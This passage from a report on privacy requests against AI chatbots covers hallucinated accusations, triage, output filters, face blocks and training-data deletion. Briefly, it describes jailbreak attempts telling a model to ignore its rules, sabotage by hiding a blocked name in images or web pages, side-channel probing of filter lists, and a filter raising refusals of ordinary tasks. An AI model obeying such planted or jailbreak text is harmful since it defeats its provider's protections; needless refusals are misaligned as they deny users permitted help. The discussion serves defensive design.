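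Lawyers disagree about whether an invented statement is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime novel in which Mia Müller robs a bank, no sensible reader will take the robbery as information about her. But the answers about her fraud conviction and about Holmen read as fact.

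Whether a reader would take a statement about a person as factual seems a better test of personal data than whether the statement has any basis in reality. The right to correction would make little sense if false information about a person could not be personal data. A court might still distinguish a wrongly recorded birthday from a murder that a model made up, but both harm the person named. The example provider treats a statement as personal data whenever a reader would take it as factual.

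That leaves the question of proof, which *TU and RE* answers only for content that someone else published. Here the provider can use what it learned from tracing the statement:

- If it finds no source for a damaging claim, it grants the request without asking for evidence. Under Article 5(2), the provider must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the accuracy principle, and it has nothing to support the claim.
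- If the model misread a source, the reviewer can see the mistake and grants the request.
- If a source does make the claim and the requester disputes it, the reviewer asks for such evidence as the person can reasonably obtain.

The search may have missed a source, so the provider will occasionally remove a true statement that it cannot support. OpenAI's position that it cannot investigate disputed facts is reasonable when a newspaper contradicts the requester, but it would be a poor answer to Holmen because no newspaper had reported the claim he disputed.

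Documents submitted with a request also need checking. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman convicted of benefit fraud who sent Google papers stating that he had been acquitted, which persuaded it to delist 150 URLs. He later asked Google to delist pages about another conviction, for fabricating court documents about that acquittal. Google then established that the papers were forged and restored all 150 URLs.

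### Which cases come first

The one-month deadline is the same for a stalking victim and for someone whose job title is out of date. The example provider therefore assigns each request a priority when it arrives, based on how severe the harm could be, how likely people are to see the statement, and whether the harm can be undone.

Severity sets the starting level because ordering by likelihood alone could put a trivial error ahead of a damaging one. If users ask about Müller 40 times a month and the fraud claim appears in 30% of the answers, 12 people read it. If they ask about a minister 200,000 times and a wrong date of birth appears in 1% of the answers, 2,000 people read it. But Müller's 12 readers may include most of the new clients she could have gained that month, while the minister loses nothing.

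| Level | Typical case | Interim block | Decision and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address of someone in danger; intimate image | 4 hours | 2 days |
| 2 | False accusation of a violent crime; health data; information about a child | 1 day | 7 days |
| 3 | Other false or outdated statement that damages work or reputation | None | 14 days |
| 4 | Everything else | None | 28 days |

These times are assumptions, and they run from when the request arrives. A case moves up one level if the statement appears in more than 20% of answers to an ordinary question, or if the harm would be irreversible. Software can roughly estimate this frequency by asking the question 20 times. Müller's case starts at level 3 and moves to level 2 because the statement appears in 30% of answers.

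An interim block stops the statement while the reviewer works on the case. It has a basis in Article 18 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to restrict the use of their data while a controller checks its disputed accuracy or considers an objection. But a candidate could abuse a block by falsely claiming to be in danger to hide a scandal for the last two days before an election. For people in public life, the example provider therefore blocks only addresses, whereabouts and intimate images before it decides.

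Reviewing urgent requests first adds little to the other requesters' wait. Suppose the 5,000 verified requests would each wait seven days if reviewers took them in order of arrival, for a total of 35,000 days. If 1,000 urgent requests go straight to a reviewer and all cases take about equally long, the total stays the same, so the other 4,000 requests wait 8.75 days each, or 1.75 days longer.

The best-known fixed deadline for removals is in the United States' Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without the depicted person's consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule covers realistic AI-generated fakes, but it applies only to visual material, so neither Müller nor Holmen could use it against a chatbot's text.

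The Act covers public services that mainly host content from their users, or that regularly publish such intimate images. A public gallery where users share their generated pictures might fit that description, but a private session with an image generator doesn't obviously do so. The example provider puts every request about an intimate image at level 1, regardless of this distinction.

### Three decisions

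Suppose Holmen had written to the example provider. The reviewer records the claim that he murdered two of his sons, and the tests show that the model produces it without retrieval. No page in the corpus supports it. The assessment ends at step 2, and Holmen doesn't have to send a certificate from the criminal records register. The case starts at level 2, so the provider blocks the claim within a day, in every wording and in answers to questions that don't mention his name. If he also asks the provider to remove the true details about his family, the reviewer grants that request too, since users have no compelling need for them.

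The next request comes from a woman who moved to escape a violent former partner. The chatbot gives out her new address, which is correct and appears in a public business register because she works from home. The register may have a legal duty to publish the address, but under the EDPB's guidelines that duty binds only the publisher, and a search engine must still weigh the person's interests. The same reasoning should hold for a chatbot. The Article 29 Working Party lists stalking among the risks that make delisting appropriate, and the reviewer finds no compelling reason to keep the address in the chatbot's answers.

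This is a level 1 case because one correct answer to the wrong person could endanger her. If the address appeared in only 2% of answers and her former partner asked ten times, he would have an 18% chance of getting it. The provider blocks the address even if its own tests never produce it. The block must also cover the reverse question, "Who lives at this address?" The test logs now contain the address, so only the reviewers on the case may open them. Before replying, the provider asks her for a safe way to reach her, since her former partner may still be able to read her email.

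A former mayor, convicted of taking bribes in 2011, is now standing for parliament and asks the chatbot's provider to remove the conviction. His sentence ended long ago, and he says the story is ruining his campaign. The provider refuses because he committed the offence in public office and is seeking office again, which gives voters a strong interest in knowing about it. In a comparable case, Google refused a prominent former politician's request to delist a Wikipedia page about a conviction he claimed was spent.

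The reviewer checks whether the chatbot describes the conviction correctly. If an appeal court later acquitted him of one of two charges, the answer has to mention it. A theft he committed at 19, long before he entered politics, would be much harder to decide. The Working Party favours delisting minor offences from long ago, but some voters might still want to know about the theft. The example provider would give that case to two reviewers.

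### Refusals and appeals

We assume that the provider grants half of the 3,500 requests. The rates in this breakdown are also assumptions and roughly follow Google's, except for false statements, which Google did not record as a separate category.

| Type of statement | Requests | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| False | 1,000 | 900 |
| True: private or sensitive details | 400 | 380 |
| True: crime outside work | 400 | 190 |
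| True: professional matters | 1,300 | 260 |
| True: political activities | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 3,500 | 1,750 |

Of the 1,750 granted requests, 700 concern statements that come from retrieval and 1,050 concern statements the weights can produce. The overall grant rate of 50% depends mostly on the mix of cases. If 500 of the requests about professional matters had concerned false statements instead, the provider would have granted about 2,100 requests under the same standards.

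The other 1,750 people receive a refusal that gives the reasons in their own case. The former mayor's letter could read: "We will continue to mention your 2011 conviction for bribery because you committed the offence as mayor and are now standing for parliament. We have corrected the answer to include your acquittal on the second charge." The letter also has to mention his right to complain to an authority or go to court. "Your request does not meet our criteria" would not satisfy the Milan court that faulted Google's standardised replies.

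A data protection authority may take a long time to resolve a complaint. noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT's inaccurate data, filed in April 2024, was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts to the Irish authority in the first months of 2026 were 60% above 2024 levels.

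The provider therefore offers its own appeal. A reviewer who did not make the original decision handles it within 14 days. If 10% of the refused requesters appeal and each appeal takes an hour, appeals take 175 hours a month, which is work for about one and a half reviewers. People can still go to an authority or a court, before or after the appeal. *TU and RE* requires a search engine that knows of proceedings over a page's accuracy to warn users about them. A chatbot can follow the same rule by adding that the person is disputing the claim in court.

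### Whether companies should decide

Many journalists attacked the *Google Spain* ruling because it let a private company decide what the public may find. The objection applies at least as strongly to chatbots. The company holds no hearing, the people who would have wanted the information never learn about the case, and the publisher usually doesn't either. Under the EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), search engines generally don't need to inform the source website, although the Article 29 Working Party allowed them to consult it before a particularly difficult decision.

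The usual reply is that the company makes only the first decision, which authorities and courts can overrule. No court could hear all 1.7 million requests that Google had received by early 2025. The newspaper article also stays online when a provider removes a statement from its chatbot. A provider that refused every request would still be deciding what its chatbot tells people about Holmen.

This reply works well for invented murder accusations and home addresses. It is weaker for true statements about people with power, because only the requester can appeal. If the provider wrongly grants the former mayor's request, voters won't notice that anything is missing. The provider also has an incentive to grant such requests, since a refusal may bring an appeal or a complaint, and it loses little when its chatbot is silent about a local politician. Google's low approval rates for political content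 show that a company can resist this incentive, but a search company may care more about complete results than a chatbot provider does.

The example provider therefore has a second reviewer check every decision to remove a true statement about someone's professional or political conduct. The breakdown above includes 280 such cases a month, which take 70 hours at 15 minutes each, or a little over half of one reviewer's time. The provider also publishes its criteria and its approval rates by category, as the Working Party in 2014 urged search engines to do.

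## Blocking answers while the model stays the same

The example provider has granted 1,750 requests this month and must reply to each within a month of receiving it. It cannot train a new model in that time, but it can add an entry to a filter in minutes. Blocking therefore comes first, even if the provider later removes the person's data from the weights.

The CNIL accepts filters only if the controller demonstrates that they work well enough and that people cannot circumvent them. A filter that misses "Mia Mueller" because its list contains only "Mia Müller" would not meet this condition. In its reply, the provider should also tell Müller that it has blocked the claim about fraud but has not changed the model.

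### Blocking a name

The simplest filter looks for an exact string of characters. The provider enters "Mia Müller", and the software blocks any answer containing that name. This takes almost no computing power. ChatGPT had such a filter in 2024, which users discovered by accident.

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, and the error message "I'm unable to produce a response" replaced the text. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter and lists five other names that triggered it: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

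Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was in fact the whistleblower. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, which may have been the start of the name filter, according to Ars Technica. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, an American law professor. He wrote about it but did not sue. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him.

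OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and that it had fixed the error. The other names stayed blocked, and OpenAI did not explain why. The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) still got the error message for Turley in April 2025.

Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes how name matching harmed one David Mayer long before ChatGPT. He was a theatre professor in Manchester, and a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. The professor had trouble travelling and making payments until he died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected to ChatGPT's block on the name. Ars Technica guesses that hundreds or even thousands of people share the name, and points out that a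 teacher with a David Mayer in class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list.

A name filter can also harm the person it is supposed to help. The filter on Turley's name stopped the false accusation against him, but it also stopped ChatGPT from mentioning his work, and he complained of being "effectively erased". If the example provider blocked Müller's name, nobody could find her practice through the chatbot. A rival accountant might pose as her and request the block for that reason.

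noyb's complaint of April 2024, in which OpenAI reportedly could not block one detail without blocking others, was about a wrong date of birth. The unnamed public figure behind it was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, as he confirmed to Fortune (2024). He is a well-known privacy campaigner, so a block on his name would have stopped many legitimate questions.

### Blocking a statement

A narrower filter blocks an answer only if it contains both a name and a topic. An entry for Schrems could block any answer that has his name near "born" and a date, and the provider would not need to know the correct date. This works fairly well for birthdays because there are few ways to state one. The claim about Müller is harder to filter because a wording such as "has had legal trouble over clients' money" contains none of the obvious words.

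The provider can also have a second model compare each answer with a list of protected statements, such as "Mia Müller of Kassel was convicted of fraud in 2019". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. The chatbot writes a draft, which the user doesn't see yet.
2. Software searches the list for the entries that share the most distinctive words with the question and the draft.
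3. A small add-on to the model reads the draft together with these entries and estimates whether the draft reveals any of them.
4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the add-on rewrites the draft. Otherwise the draft goes out unchanged.

Here is how the three methods would handle some answers, if the third works as intended:

| Answer | Exact name | Name and topic | Comparison with the protected statement |
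|---|---|---|---|
| "Mia Müller was convicted of fraud." | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Mia Mueller hat ihre Mandanten betrogen." ("... cheated her clients") | Misses | Misses, unless the entry includes this spelling and German words | Blocks |
| "Mia Müller gave a talk on preventing fraud." | Blocks wrongly | Blocks wrongly | Allows |
| "Mia Müller, a dentist in Rostock, was convicted of fraud." | Blocks wrongly | Blocks wrongly | Allows |
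| "One accountant in Kassel with a fraud conviction has an office by the station." | Misses | Misses | Blocks, if the search finds the entry |

The last answer is the hardest to block, because it identifies Müller without naming her. Kim and colleagues tested such cases with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. One protected fact was that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer. The researchers asked what career the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" pursues. On indirect questions like this one, their system, which compares answers, reduced leaks by 69.2% compared with the unprotected model, so almost a third remained. A filter that examined only the questions reduced leaks by 11.2%, and a method that altered the weights reduced them by 6.7%. With the researchers' system, answers took 1.32 times as long on average.

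A provider's add-on should remove the offending sentence and put nothing in its place, rather than rewrite the answer as this system does. In the paper's illustration, the engineer becomes a chef. That does no harm to an invented author, but a chatbot that replaced Müller's fraud conviction with a made-up bankruptcy would give her a new reason to complain.

The filter also has to allow information that users supply themselves. Müller may want the chatbot's help with a letter that begins "Your newspaper wrongly reported that I was convicted of fraud", and a crude filter would block her request. Kim and colleagues count information as a leak only if it could not be inferred from the question. But if a user asks "Was Mia Müller convicted of fraud?" and the chatbot replies "Yes", the filter has to block the answer because it adds a confirmation.

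### Tests with other wordings and languages

Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, tested two filters that read the user's question and decide whether to refuse it. One is a classifier trained on examples of questions to refuse and questions to answer. The other, which they developed, converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close this is to the protected topics. If the question is close, a language model uses short written rules about those topics to decide whether to refuse. The table gives the results for 5% of TOFU's invented authors.

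| Version of the question | Classifier: protected questions refused | Two-step filter: protected questions refused | Two-step filter: other questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 94.0% | 3.9% |
| Paraphrased | 93.5% | 94.0% | 6.2% |
| French | 57.5% | 96.5% | 5.2% |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 94.0% | 4.7% |
| Russian | 15.0% | 97.5% | 8.3% |

The classifier loses most of its protection when the user writes in Russian, so testing only in English would make it look like the better filter. The two-step filter instead measures closeness with a multilingual model. The word search in Kim and colleagues' system may share the classifier's weakness, since a German draft has few words in common with an English entry. The example provider therefore stores each protected statement in the languages its reviewers test.

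Pan and Wang's filter still refused at least 94% of the protected questions when users told the model to ignore its rules or to play an unrestricted character. A provider can undo a block by deleting the rule, which is useful when a request turns out to be fraudulent. But a filter that reads only questions suits people who want the chatbot to say nothing about them. The question "Who is Mia Müller?" doesn't show that the answer will mention fraud, so the filter would have to refuse every question about her.

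Pan and Wang ran their filter with up to 20 successive requests, and Kim and colleagues did the same. The example provider handles more than 20 requests a day.

### Instructions, web pages and refusal training

A provider can also put an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the user's question. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tests the wording "You are a model that knows absolutely nothing about", followed by an author's name. Such instructions are quick to write but imprecise. When Kim and colleagues told a small model to avoid hazardous biology, its accuracy fell from 62% to 53% on that subject, but also from 55% to 44% on general knowledge. Current models follow instructions much better. Still, 12,000 instructions of 30 tokens each would add 360,000 tokens to every question, and a user might get the chatbot to recite the list. Pan and Wang keep the prompt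 shorter by adding only the few rules closest to the question.

When the statement comes from a fetched page, as in 700 of the 1,750 granted cases, the provider can exclude that page. The software removes the page's address, and those of its mobile version, saved copies and known reprints, from the search results before they reach the model. As in delisting, it makes sense to exclude the page only for questions about the requester, because an article about the dentist in Rostock is still a good source on the dentist.

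After excluding a page, the reviewer has to ask the question again with retrieval on, because the chatbot may find the same story elsewhere or give a false answer from its weights. For instance, excluding too many pages about Holmen could bring back the murder accusation that noyb believes web search ended.

Developers can also train a model to refuse to reveal certain kinds of private facts. They pair example questions, such as requests for a private person's home address, with refusals. They also include similar questions that the model should answer, such as where a restaurant is, so that it learns the difference. This training does change the weights, but it usually alters the model's behaviour without removing what it has learned, so further training can bring the facts back. It also takes effect only with a new version of the model, and it is better suited to blocking types of information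 than to blocking information about particular people.

### Faces and voices

Blocking Müller's name does little to prevent fake images of her. She is an accountant from Kassel, and the image generator was probably trained on too few pictures of her to draw her from her name. Someone who wants a fake picture of her is more likely to upload a photo, and the request can then leave out her name, as in "put this woman in a prison cell".

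A likeness block compares faces instead. Müller sends the provider a few photos, and software turns her face into a list of numbers. The software does the same with each face in an uploaded photo or a generated image, and blocks the image if any face's list is similar enough to hers. It checks a sample of frames in a video, and compares recordings in the same way for a voice generator.

These comparisons produce more false matches as the list grows. If 2,000 people have asked for a likeness block and the software mistakes one person for another once in a million comparisons, each generated face has about a 0.2% chance of wrongly matching someone on the list (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2000). A provider whose model generates ten million faces a month would wrongly block about 20,000 of them. If the provider checked faces only when the user had uploaded a photo or named a person, and a tenth of the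 faces came from such requests, the number would fall to about 2,000.

The law makes this harder. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, facial measurements used to identify someone are sensitive data, and a company generally needs the person's explicit consent to process them. Müller can consent when she sends her photos, but the provider has not asked the other people whose faces its software measures. A provider can avoid much of this problem by letting users animate a face or copy a voice only after they show that it is their own, for instance by reading a random sentence aloud. This rule also protects people who have never heard of the provider.

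### General rules or a list of people

The CNIL prefers general rules for text as well. It recommends that systems detect personal data in their answers and replace it with a neutral label, unless the system is meant to produce such data. Where this is not possible, it would fall back on a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. A general rule protects people who never file a request, and it needs no list that could leak.

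To apply such a rule, the provider needs software that recognises personal data. In 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that marks eight kinds of personal data, including private people's names, addresses and phone numbers, and is meant to leave public information alone. OpenAI reports an F1 score of 96% on a common benchmark. This score combines recall (the share of the personal data the software finds) with precision (the share of the marked passages that are personal data).

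*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports much lower scores for the filter on most of 32 other benchmarks. Its F1 score was 60% on German customer messages and 46% on medical texts. In the medical texts, it found 82% of the personal data, but 68% of the passages it marked were wrong. It did better with email addresses (78%) than with people's names (40%). For names, it scored 3% in Ukrainian text and 4% in Persian text.

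These results probably understate the filter's performance somewhat. Uppala counted a passage as correct only if it began and ended at exactly the right characters. The Ukrainian and Persian tests also used general text, which presumably names many public figures whom the filter is supposed to ignore. But the filter scored 40% on English text from the same collection, so it is clearly much weaker in some languages.

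Older tools have different gaps. In *REDACT* (2026), Microsoft's rule-based tool Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of those the writer had disguised. It found 7% of the most sensitive data, while the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), a combination of methods found 61% of the personal data, while GPT-4o alone found 44%. A provider that wants to enforce general rules will therefore probably have to pay for a language model to check the answers.

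Even a perfect detector would not settle every request. A rule against unsupported criminal accusations would help both Müller and Holmen. But no general rule would have fixed Schrems's date of birth, because it would also have blocked correct birth dates, which users may reasonably ask for when the person is a public figure. A rule against home addresses would not protect the woman who fled her former partner, because a register lists hers as a business address. A rule that hid every allegation against a public figure would have protected Turley, but it would also have hidden the former mayor's bribery conviction.

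The example provider uses both general rules and a list of protected statements. We assume that the rules stop the statement in 750 of the 1,750 granted cases. The statements in the other 1,000 cases go on the list, which grows to 12,000 entries within a year.

### How many harmless answers a filter blocks

If the chatbot gives a billion answers a month, even a filter that wrongly blocks only one harmless answer in 10,000 would block 100,000 harmless answers a month.

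Whether this is acceptable depends on how many answers the filter blocks correctly. The claim about Müller would reach 12 readers a month. If the same is true of all 12,000 entries, 144,000 answers a month would contain a protected statement. A filter that catches 90% of them would correctly block about 130,000 answers and mistakenly block 100,000, so 43% of its blocks would be wrong.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless text, so it sets the detectors to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on real chats before comparing how much personal data they find. This is a sensible way to compare them, but at that rate the example provider would wrongly block a million answers a month.

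A second check reduces the number of harmless answers that the provider blocks. Suppose a cheap first check flags 1% of the harmless answers, or ten million, and a careful second check wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of these. The provider then blocks 10,000 harmless answers instead of 100,000. At 0.1 cents per careful check, it pays about 10,000 euros a month, compared with a million for carefully checking all billion answers.

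The second check may help less than its own error rate suggests, because both checks can err on the same answers. When Pan and Wang used their filter to block hazardous knowledge, the first check alone refused 5.0% of general-knowledge questions and the second alone refused 27.4%. If these errors were independent, the two checks together would have refused 1.4%, but they refused 3.1%.

More thorough filtering can also make a system less useful. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a recent OpenAI model, given explicit information on what each answer could reveal, edited AI agents' finished answers to remove sensitive connections between facts. Full disclosures fell by about 99%, but refusals of ordinary tasks increased.

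Users rarely report when an answer is blocked by mistake, because they don't know what it would have contained. The provider has to look for these mistakes itself, for instance by having reviewers read a random sample of blocked answers every week.

### Exposure, sabotage and ways around the filter

ChatGPT's error message made its list of blocked names easy to discover. People tried out names, shared the ones that failed, and guessed at the reasons. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* notes that Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data, and concludes that OpenAI simply blocked his name. Zittrain's name was also blocked, but he had made no such request. A block can therefore reveal that someone made a request, or wrongly suggest that they did.

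The example provider therefore shows no special message. A user who asks about Müller learns that she is an accountant in Kassel, and nothing indicates that a sentence is missing. The omission stays hidden only if the filter covers every product. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains how outsiders can learn what a filter contains by comparing a model's output with and without it. ChatGPT's name filter allowed this comparison because it did not apply to OpenAI's API.

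Blocked names also gave people a way to sabotage the chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and the user might not have known why. Ars Technica suggests that a website could also hide a blocked name in its pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them. Such sabotage is much harder if the filter removes one sentence and lets the rest of the answer continue. An attacker who hid the claim about Müller in a web page could then at most make the chatbot omit that claim.

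Developer access is a more serious gap. A business customer could use the example provider's model to build a service that checks tradespeople, and that service might tell people that Müller is a fraudster long after the provider's own chatbot has stopped. The CNIL expects the provider to make sure that other companies using the model have filters in place, and to give them the means to apply those filters. The example provider can apply the filters on its own servers by checking every answer before it reaches the customer.

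The provider cannot block answers from weights that people have downloaded. It could supply a filter with the weights, but the filter's list of protected statements would reveal to every user the names of the people who asked for protection and the claims they wanted to suppress.

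## Deleting training data and keeping people out of later collections

The filter stops the chatbot from repeating the claim about Müller, but the pages about her are still in the training corpus, and the next model would learn from them. She asked the example provider to delete everything it has about her, so it has to find those pages, remove them from every copy it controls, and stop the next web crawl from collecting them again. The deletion won't affect the chatbot's answers about her until the provider trains a model on the cleaned corpus.

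We assume that 2,500 requests a month lead to deletions from the corpus. This is more than the 1,750 requests the provider granted about the chatbot's answers, because people can object to training even if the chatbot never repeats the statement they complained about.

### Finding a person's pages

If Müller sends the web address of an article about her, the provider can use an index of crawled addresses to find the stored copy. Not every provider has such an index. The CNIL considers that the GDPR does not require a provider to keep the address of each scraped page, only enough documentation of its sources to honour people's rights. An address index also doesn't help with pages that Müller doesn't know about.

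For those, the provider searches the text for her name. It now needs every page about her, not only those that might have caused the fraud claim it traced earlier. The search should include "Mia Mueller", "Müller, Mia" and any earlier surname, along with context such as Kassel or her firm's name. Suppose each request gives 20 candidate pages, of which 12 are about the requester, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each candidate. The 2,500 requests then take about 420 hours a month, the work of three and a half reviewers.

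Near-duplicate search starts from a page that the provider has already found and looks for reprints. Software cuts each text into overlapping pieces of five words. The similarity J of two texts is the number of pieces that both contain, divided by the number of different pieces in the two together. A 400-word article about Müller has 396 such pieces. Suppose a news portal drops the last 50 words and adds 30 words of its own at the top. The reprint has 376 pieces and shares 346 of them with the original, so

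J = 346 / (396 + 376 − 346) = 0.81

Comparing every pair of pages this way would take far too long for billions of pages. A common shortcut, MinHash, converts each piece into a number by a fixed scrambling rule and keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages get the same smallest number with probability J. The software does this with 100 different rules, divides the results into 20 groups of five, and compares two pages closely only if all five numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

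1 − (1 − J^5)^20

It is more than 99.9% for the reprint and 0.6% for a page with J = 0.2. If a journalist retold the story in different words, J would be close to zero and the search would miss the retold version.

None of these methods finds a forum post about "the accountant by the station" or a photo of Müller without a caption. The CNIL accepts such limits. A provider that blurred the faces in its pictures to protect people does not have to keep the originals in case someone later asks for deletion. A provider that can't identify people in its corpus doesn't have to keep the corpus just to answer requests. But if Müller has posted in a tax forum as "zahlenfee84", she can tell the provider that those posts are hers.

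### Deleting a page or a passage

The provider can delete a newspaper profile of Müller entirely. If a page from a professional register lists 300 accountants, the provider removes only her entry. If a report on a charity run names her among the finishers, the provider can replace her name with a neutral label. An invented name would be a poor substitute because it might belong to somebody else.

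Before deleting pages that correctly describe Müller as an accountant in Kassel, the provider should tell her that the next model will have less correct information about her and may falsely link her to a different crime. She may prefer that the provider delete only the false or unwelcome pages. In either case, the provider should keep the block on the fraud claim.

### Backups and copies

Suppose the provider deletes Müller's pages on 10 March. A storage system fails on 20 March, and engineers restore a backup from 1 March, which brings the pages back. Searching every backup for every request would be slow and could damage the backups. California's rules for data brokers offer a workable compromise by letting a broker postpone deletion from a backup until it restores the backup or uses it commercially (quoted in Tobin, 2026, *What the Count Counts*). The example provider keeps a log of deletions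 outside its backups and repeats those deletions after every restoration. It also destroys each backup after 90 days, an assumed period.

The provider has to keep copies of some deleted pages temporarily, because most unlearning methods need the text that the model is supposed to forget. It moves these pages to a locked store until the next unlearning run and then destroys them. The software that assembles new training data has no access to this store.

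When a provider shares a dataset, the CNIL recommends giving recipients access through an application programming interface (API), particularly in the riskiest cases. Recipients then fetch pages from the provider's server, so deleting a page there removes it for everyone who hasn't saved a copy. Failing that, the provider should log who downloads the data so it can notify them of deletions. It should also encourage recipients to replace old versions of a dataset or model. A deletion notice should list page addresses but not names, because otherwise fifty research groups would learn that Müller had asked for removal.

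### When a court forbids deletion

In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other news publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, wanted the logs as possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains the order covered chats that users had deleted, which the company normally erases within 30 days. It applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to much developer traffic, but not to Enterprise and Edu customers or to developers whose agreements rule out storage.

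The two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from keeping new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 website domains that the publishers named, wherever the users were.

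Suppose a neighbour in Kassel and a cousin in Chicago each asked ChatGPT about Müller in June 2025 and deleted their chats the next day. After September, OpenAI could erase the neighbour's chat but had to keep the cousin's. Where Müller lived made no difference. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access the stored data. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). It is unclear whether the logs include chats that users had deleted.

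The same conflict could arise over a training corpus. A newspaper that sues the example provider for copying its articles may want the provider to preserve pages that Müller wants deleted. The GDPR's exception for legal claims can justify keeping these pages as evidence, but not training on them. The provider therefore moves them to a separate store, tells Müller why it still has them, and deletes them once they no longer have to be kept for the case.

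### When the next crawl collects the page again

The newspaper's article about Müller is still online, so the provider's crawler may store it again as a new page a week after the deletion. Blocking the article's address works until the newspaper moves the article to its archive or another site reprints it. To keep Müller out for longer, the provider needs a suppression list to check whenever it collects data. That list has to contain something that identifies her, even though she asked the provider to delete everything.

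California has written this compromise into law. From 1 January 2027, residents can have a business delete information about them that it obtained from third parties, and the business may keep a suppression list (*California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, from the state privacy agency CalPrivacy, 2026). The law limits what the business may keep to a record of the request and the minimum data needed to make the deletion last (text at CalMatters, 2026). If Müller lived in Fresno, she could then make an AI company delete a profile of her that it had bought, but probably not the newspaper article, because it is public information.

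### DROP, California's deletion platform

California also runs the most developed system for deleting people's data from many companies at once, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). With a single free request, a resident can tell over 600 data brokers to delete their personal information and stop selling it, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). The platform opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* sets out the brokers' part of the procedure:

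1. The resident proves that they live in California through a separate state service, which passes only the result to DROP.
2. They enter details such as their name, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number. They can add identifiers for a phone, television or car. DROP immediately converts the details into hashes, codes that nobody can directly turn back into the original text.
3. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists of hashes that fit its records. There are six lists, including one for email addresses and one that combines name, date of birth and ZIP code.
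4. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for identical codes.
5. If a code matches one person, the broker deletes all the information about them that the law doesn't exempt, including its own inferences. If the code matches several people, it stops selling the data of all of them. Its service providers must do the same.
6. The broker reports the result and keeps the identifiers it needs to check new data before selling them.

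Nobody has to repeat a request. If a broker finds no record of someone in September but buys a file about them in December, it must delete the new data and correct the status it reported. The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026) shortens the cycle from 45 days to 30, presumably from 1 January 2027, when most California laws signed this year take effect.

DROP shows each user one of five statuses for every broker:

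| Status | Meaning | What the broker may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | The broker found the person and deleted their data | Exempt data, data the person gave it directly, backups |
| Record exempted | It found the person, but the law lets it keep the data | The exempt data |
| Record opted out of sale | The identifier matched several people | Everything, but it may not sell or share the data |
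| Record not found | No code matched | Anything it stores under other identifiers |
| Pending | It has not processed the request yet | Everything |

A broker that fails to process requests risks a fine of $200 per person per day. If it went 30 days without processing requests from 1,000 people in its records, the fine could reach $6 million. *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 2026) lists much smaller penalties from before August, roughly $35,000 to $57,000, for failing to register. In August the state also acted against a broker called LocateSmarter. *California takes historic action against data brokers* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) reports that the company had registered late and had demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out of sales.

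### First results

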